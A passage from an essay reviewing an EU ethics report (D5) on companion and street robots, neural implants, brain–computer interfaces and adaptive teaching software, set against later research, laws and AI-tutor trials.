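D5 describes a harm from robot companions that is less visible than a physical injury such as a torn tendon. Designers of these robots often give the user a role. Kismet, a robot head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, had big eyes and a babyish face so that people would treat it as an infant, and Sony's AIBO put its buyer in the role of a pet owner. Jutta Weber, one of D5's editors, had criticised this approach in *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* (2005). In her view, it exploits people's readiness to respond to helplessness and builds stereotypes about care, traditionally women's work, into the machine.

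Making a robot look like a baby also hides technical failure. When a robot that looks like an adult misunderstands a question, the user sees a defect, but the user of a babylike robot may repeat the question more slowly and feel needed. But people also enjoy dolls and novels knowing they aren't real, and pets knowing they understand little of what they hear. The objection is strongest where the user cannot tell that the robot's behaviour is simulated, as with some people with dementia, or where a company profits from an attachment it deliberately encouraged.

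D5 advises against care robots that replace human contact. Robert and Linda Sparrow had similarly argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots cannot meet old people's social and emotional needs and would probably reduce the little company many of them have. But someone who now waits an hour for help to reach the toilet may prefer a machine that comes at once, and may find it less embarrassing. Robots that lift patients or watch for falls at night could also give staff more time to talk.

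Whether staff get that time depends on the employer, but some evidence is encouraging. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts. Japan has a severe shortage of carers, so the result might differ in a country with more applicants.

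The best-known trial of a companion robot, by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017), offers some support to both sides. It included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received PARO, a robotic seal that moves and responds to touch, some received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

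### The forecast about empathy

D5 predicted that robots would not acquire empathy or adequate language for decades. The forecast about language proved wrong in about fifteen years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A companion robot can now use such a model over the internet, although moving safely around a kitchen remains a separate problem.

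Machines can also write replies that health professionals find empathetic. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to compare a doctor's answer to each with one from ChatGPT. The professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but fewer than 5% of the doctors'. These doctors were unpaid volunteers writing short replies, so the study is a poor guide to how doctors treat patients in person.

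Ratings of a machine's answers can't show that it feels any concern. People care whether it does. In experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same AI-written reply as less empathic when they believed it came from an AI. If D5's forecast was about felt empathy, it has not been refuted, but D5 contains no test that could refute it.

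D5's advice about human contact is more relevant to companions that converse well, since they are a more tempting substitute for people than a robot dog is. In a four-week study of 981 chatbot users by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This was a correlation, and the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

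### DustBot and the street

DustBot was an EU project that ran from 2006 to 2009 under the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. Its engineers built two kinds of robot. One swept streets, and the other, DustCart, collected rubbish from people's doors on request. D5 examined the project while the robots were still being developed.

The first concern was jobs, because street cleaning employs many people with few qualifications, who may struggle to find other work. Studies of industrial robots have found mixed effects on employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new jobs in services made up for the losses in manufacturing. Even if total employment does not fall, former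 street cleaners may not get the new jobs. A city could at least plan retraining and redeployment before it orders robots.

The next concern was privacy. A robot needs cameras or other sensors to avoid people, and one that collects rubbish by appointment could also record who throws away what, and when. The operator can limit this by storing less, but other people find uses for the images it keeps. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Los Angeles, had given the police footage for an investigation into an attempt to steal one of its robots. The company had a good reason to help, but the same cameras also film everyone else on the pavement.

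A street robot has to operate safely around children, dogs and people who cannot step aside quickly. Driving slowly reduces the damage from a collision, but a slow robot can still block a wheelchair.

Italy's highway code defines vehicles as machines of any kind that travel on roads "guided by man". DustCart had no driver, so it was neither a vehicle under this definition nor a pedestrian. This left it unclear whether the robot could use the road and which rules on registration and insurance applied.

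The town of Peccioli in Tuscany got around this problem locally in the summer of 2010, when DustCart collected rubbish there for about two months. *DustCart, an autonomous robot for door-to-door garbage collection* (2011), by Gabriele Ferri and colleagues, describes the trial. The town adapted its streets to the robot and staff supervised it, so the trial showed that the service could work under favourable conditions, but much less about how it would cope with ordinary traffic. Pericle Salvini and colleagues reported in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (2010) that some passers-by bullied the robots during public demonstrations. Safety engineers therefore have to consider mistreatment of the robot as well as the danger it may pose to people.

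Later laws mostly avoid the Italian problem by creating a category for small robots. Since April 2023, Japan has allowed remotely operated machines on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour, largely under pedestrian rules, if the operator notifies the authorities. Pennsylvania has classed delivery robots as pedestrians since 2020. Sweeping machines in Europe will come under a new EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its requirements for autonomous mobile machinery include a way for a human supervisor to monitor and stop it remotely.

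Cities differ over whether they want delivery robots. Toronto's council banned them from pavements in December 2021 after disability advocates warned that the robots would obstruct people. Chicago has allowed them under a pilot since 2022, but in late 2025 thousands of residents signed a petition to pause the pilot until the city released safety data and held public hearings.

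## Implants, brain–computer interfaces and adaptive teaching software

An implant is harder to avoid than a delivery robot because it is inside the body, and removing it may require surgery. D5's case study of implants ranges from devices that doctors already used routinely in 2008 to experiments on healthy people. The engineer Kevin Warwick, who co-wrote the case study, had carried out the best-known of these experiments on himself.

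### Implants for patients and volunteers

A cochlear implant lets many deaf people follow speech. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor divides it into bands of pitch and sends the result by radio to a receiver under the scalp. A wire with up to 22 electrodes runs from the receiver into the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, where each electrode stimulates the nerve fibres for one range of pitch. Music often sounds poor because these few electrodes replace about 3,500 sensory cells.

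The main dispute is about children, who benefit most from getting a cochlear implant in their first years, before they can have a view about it. Some deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority and object when surgeons treat deafness as a defect. Parents can answer that a child who gets an implant early can still learn to sign, while one who gets it at 15 may never understand speech well. This is a good reason to operate early, but it doesn't justify keeping sign language from the child.

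In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the collarbone. The pulses can greatly reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but they sometimes change mood and judgement. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient who became manic under stimulation and was severely disabled without it. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off and his judgement was sound. He decided to keep it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors respected his autonomy by asking him then, but he had to live with the decision in a manic state.

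Artificial limbs can also restore sensation. In 2014 Stanisa Raspopovic and colleagues connected sensors in an artificial hand to electrodes in the arm nerves of Dennis Aabo Sørensen, a Danish amputee. While blindfolded, he could tell hard objects from soft ones and recognise some shapes.

An implanted RFID (radio-frequency identification) chip is about as big as a grain of rice and transmits a number when a reader powers it, without affecting the nervous system. In 2004 the FDA cleared one, the VeriChip, so that hospitals could look up patients' medical records, and a Barcelona nightclub used it to let regular guests pay for drinks. John Halamka and colleagues showed in 2006 that an attacker could easily copy the number. Employers could also pressure workers to accept a chip, and Wisconsin banned compulsory chipping in 2006.

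Warwick's experiment began in March 2002, when surgeons placed an array of 100 electrodes in the median nerve of his healthy left arm. This nerve moves some of the hand's muscles and carries feeling from the thumb and nearby fingers. During the 96 days he kept the implant, Warwick used signals from the nerve to control an artificial hand and an electric wheelchair. His team also sent signals into the nerve so that he could sense how far objects were from an ultrasonic sensor.

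The experiment showed that such a connection could work in both directions, but a test on one volunteer can't establish that it is safe. Warwick understood the risks better than almost any patient could, so his consent was unusually well informed. He also had a professional stake in implants for healthy people, so D5's judgements about the risks and benefits of such implants need independent support.

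### Therapy and enhancement

On the usual definition, therapy restores normal functioning and enhancement goes beyond it. The philosopher Norman Daniels discusses two boys who will grow to 160 centimetres without growth hormone, one because of a hormone deficiency and the other because his parents are short. Only the first has a disease, so only he would receive therapy, although both would suffer the same disadvantages and benefit equally from treatment. Daniels still defends the distinction as a workable limit on what a health system owes people.

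According to D5, the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw for implants. The array that gave Warwick an extra sense could also help a paralysed person to steer a wheelchair. *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework* (Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues, 2023), written for a later EU project, reviews a framework that separates a technology, the artefact built with it and the application of that artefact. This distinction helps explain the difficulty, because therapy and enhancement are applications and nobody can tell from the device alone which one it serves.

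The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, tried to set limits on enhancing implants in a 2005 opinion that Capurro helped to draft. It accepted them mainly where they bring consenting people into the "normal" range, and wanted access to depend on need rather than wealth. A strict reading would rule out Warwick's extra sense even for an informed adult who pays for it, and falling outside the "normal" range is not a strong enough reason to do so.

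Regulators can address safety without deciding whether a device has a medical purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers certain brain stimulators that have none, such as headsets sold to improve concentration. The distinction between medical and non-medical uses still matters for deciding what public insurance should pay for.

Patients also depend on the manufacturer long after the operation. Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision, then stopped supporting it. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people with the company's implants could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. Doctors who ask for consent to an implant should therefore explain what will happen if the company fails.

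### How brain–computer interfaces work

Output brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) record brain activity, for example to move a cursor, and input BCIs, such as cochlear implants, stimulate the nervous system. Some devices do both. In February 2025 the FDA approved a Medtronic deep brain stimulator that adjusts its pulses to the brain activity it records.

Engineers have to trade safety against detail. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery but pick up only the combined activity of huge numbers of cells. Electrodes on the surface of the brain give a sharper signal, and electrodes inside it can record single cells, at the risk of bleeding, infection and scarring.

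D5 illustrates the loss of signal with a cell that produces 300 microvolts at a distance of 100 micrometres, and assumes that the voltage falls with the square of the distance. It gives the result at 2 centimetres as 25 picovolts, which is wrong. Two centimetres is 200 times as far, so the voltage is 40,000 times smaller:

300 microvolts ÷ 200² = 0.0075 microvolts = 7.5 nanovolts

D5's figure is too small by a factor of 300. Its conclusion still holds, because scalp recordings contain several microvolts of noise, which would hide a signal of either size. Scalp electrodes work only because many cells are active in synchrony.

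The P300 speller shows how a BCI can use such a weak signal. P300 is a small positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event they were waiting for. Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin used it in 1988 to let people spell without moving:

1. A screen shows letters and other symbols in a grid of six rows and six columns.
2. The user looks for one letter and silently counts each time it lights up.
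3. The computer flashes every row and column in random order, so 2 of every 12 flashes include the chosen letter.
4. It records the voltage after each flash and averages the recordings for each row and column.
5. It selects the row and column with the strongest P300, and the letter where they cross.

Averaging is necessary because the noise is larger than the signal. If a P300 of 5 microvolts is mixed with 20 microvolts of random noise, averaging *n* recordings reduces the noise to 20/√*n* microvolts, so 16 rounds reduce it to 5. At eight flashes a second, 16 rounds take 24 seconds, which allows 2.5 letters a minute, close to the 2.3 that Farwell and Donchin reported.

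Communication through implanted electrodes is now far faster. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to speak, a computer identified 97.5% of his words correctly, and he could converse at about 32 words a minute.

Companies are turning such research into products. In 2025 the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin electrode film to stay on the brain's surface for up to 30 days and allowed Paradromics to start a trial of a speech implant. That September, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that 12 people had its implant. In March 2026 China's regulator approved an implant from Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects using a powered glove.

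### Control, dignity and identity

BCIs can restore some autonomy to paralysed people, but they usually rely on software that makes some of the decisions. A wheelchair user may choose "kitchen" and leave the steering to the chair. Federica Lucivero and Tamburrini argued in *Ethical monitoring of brain-machine interfaces* (2008) that a robotic controller between the user's intention and the movement can limit autonomy. The user does not choose the route, and the chair may refuse a command it classifies as dangerous. Someone who could not otherwise move will usually accept this, but the user should be able to decide how far the chair may override their commands.

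Shared control also complicates responsibility. If the chair hits a visitor, the user may have given a bad command, the BCI may have misread a good one, or the steering may have failed. Users and software adapt to each other, which makes their contributions harder to separate. For learning robots, D5 proposes compensation without proof of blame. That works here too, and it spares users from having to prove what they were thinking.

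Misreadings matter most when a patient uses a BCI to consent to treatment. If the system reads "yes" and "no" correctly 80% of the time, one answer is too weak a basis for surgery. Asking five times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to 94%, but only if the errors are independent. If the patient is drowsy or has misunderstood the question, all five answers may be wrong.

The argument about dignity concerns people whose brains serve as parts of a machine. In *Brain to Computer Communication* (2009), Tamburrini calls this a "sub-personal" use of human beings. For example, an analyst can watch satellite images flash past while a computer detects the P300 that marks a suspicious one. The signal that patients use to spell can therefore also help find military targets, which makes the technology dual-use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tested the idea with a threat-detection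 camera. It reported in 2012 that adding a person wearing an EEG cap (scalp electrodes) cut false alarms from 810 an hour to five.

A radar operator also uses their perception to serve a weapon system, and few people think this violates the operator's dignity. But the operator decides what to report, while the computer can act on an analyst's P300 brain signal before the analyst has formed a judgement. Letting the analyst review each image before anyone acts on it would answer much of the objection.

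Tamburrini argued that a BCI introduced early enough might protect the personal identity of someone who loses all movement. His argument relies on some researchers' suspicion that such people gradually lose goal-directed thought as well, because nothing they want has any effect. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues cast doubt on this suspicion when they reported that a completely paralysed man with implanted electrodes had spelled out sentences, including requests for food. He was only one patient, however, and *PLOS Biology* had earlier retracted a paper on such patients by some of the same researchers. Even if the suspicion is wrong, there is still a case for giving these patients a way to communicate.

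Removing a device can threaten identity too. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2023) interviewed a woman with epilepsy whose implant had warned her of coming seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself, but had to give it up when the company behind the trial ran out of money. Lucivero and Tamburrini's proposal to monitor BCI users for changes in identity and autonomy should therefore also cover the period after a trial.

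### Rules for brain data

Mental privacy has become a more practical concern since 2008. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with implants to imagine saying sentences, and decoded the words with up to 74% accuracy. The system could also pick up some inner speech that participants had not been told to produce, such as numbers during a counting task. To prevent this, the researchers made the system start decoding only after the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The password protects users against accidental disclosure, but a manufacturer that controls the software could bypass it.

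In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-therapeutic use on children. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information.

### Adaptive teaching software

An adaptive hypermedia system also models a person's mind, but from clicks and test answers rather than brain signals. It has three parts. The content model divides a subject into concepts and records how they depend on one another, such as fractions coming before percentages. The user model stores assumptions about a particular student. The adaptation model contains the rules that connect the two, such as "hide the link to percentages until the student passes the test on fractions".

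INSPIRE, which Kyparisia Papanikolaou, Maria Grigoriadou and colleagues developed in Greece, built lessons around a goal the student chose. It adapted them to the student's knowledge and "learning style", so a student classed as an activist might start with an exercise and one classed as a theorist with an explanation. Students could inspect and change the system's model of them.

That precaution was wise, because the evidence for learning styles is poor. Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed it in 2008, the year of D5, and found almost no sound studies showing that students learn better when teaching matches their style. So a user model can collect personal data for years without any educational benefit.

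PUSH, a Swedish system by Kristina Höök and colleagues, helped engineers use a large technical manual. It guessed the reader's task from their actions and opened the sections that seemed relevant, and the reader could correct the guess. A wrong guess delayed an engineer by a few seconds, but school software that underestimates a child might keep them on easy material for months, and the child may not know enough to object.

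D5 bases its ethical model for adaptive teaching software on professional codes. This suits teaching because engineers and teachers already have duties of confidentiality, fairness and care. D5 holds instructors responsible for how they use the software and warns that they may come to depend on it. But a code of conduct binds individual professionals, and a teacher can do little about a profile that a company designed and a school bought.

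The AI Act puts duties on the company and the school. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, assess a student's appropriate level, detect cheating in tests or evaluate learning outcomes, including where the results steer later teaching. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. Most adaptive tutors that grade students would therefore count as high-risk once the postponed duties apply. Older systems that follow only rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, though they can misjudge a student just as badly. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

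### Do AI tutors help?

Newer tutors use language models to write explanations, where INSPIRE selected from prepared pages. Randomised trials reported in 2026 reach conflicting results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in 24 of the 48 classrooms used the Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons. They introduced the topic, had pairs of students work with the tutor and then led a discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the tablets and the pair work.

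Liu, Sweet and colleagues found the opposite in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a study of 2,379 students at an American university. Where they could compare sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

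A larger university trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), was more encouraging. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated business partners. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design, which would support D5's emphasis on instructors' responsibility. But the instructors studied by Liu and colleagues had some of this freedom too, since they chose the tutor's course materials and teaching mode.

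How students used the tools may explain more. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% involved practice or test preparation. Students in the 19-university trial most often said they valued practice and exam preparation. The outcome measures also differed. Final grades can include credit for coursework and participation, so a student who skips online activities may lose marks without having learned less.

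Access to an AI tutor achieves little if students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Math achievement rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises alone. The typical student wrote to the tutor in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. By contrast, *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Its participants had accepted an invitation to take part, so they were probably more willing to work with a tutor than children in a remedial class.

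The benefits may also go to the students who need them least. In Sierra Leone, students gained 0.195 SD more for each standard deviation of prior skill. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 SD, and one equally far above average gained 0.45 SD. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

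Some evidence also supports the concern in D5 about dependent teachers. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial in which students felt less motivated if their teachers had access to an AI assistant, and students of the weaker teachers also scored lower in final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suggested that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch". Sungu also took part in the 19-university trial, where instructors had to help design the tools.

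### Teaching software as a model for AI agents

The adaptive teaching software, D5's only software agent, is a good example of the many programs that profile people and decide what they see, such as news feeds and shopping sites. A student who cannot tell why a link has disappeared is in much the same position as someone who cannot tell why a news feed left out a story.

D5's teaching software case is a poor model for agents that act on a user's behalf. A teaching program's decisions only affect what appears on the screen, where a teacher can check them. An agent that buys goods, sends messages or changes files can commit its user to something, and can harm people who never agreed to deal with it. Programs that bid in online auctions already did some of this in 2008. Professional codes are less useful for these agents because the person giving the instructions is often an ordinary customer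 with no professional duties. D5's account of learning robots, with its questions about who pays for unforeseen damage and what the machine should record, fits these agents better than the software case does.
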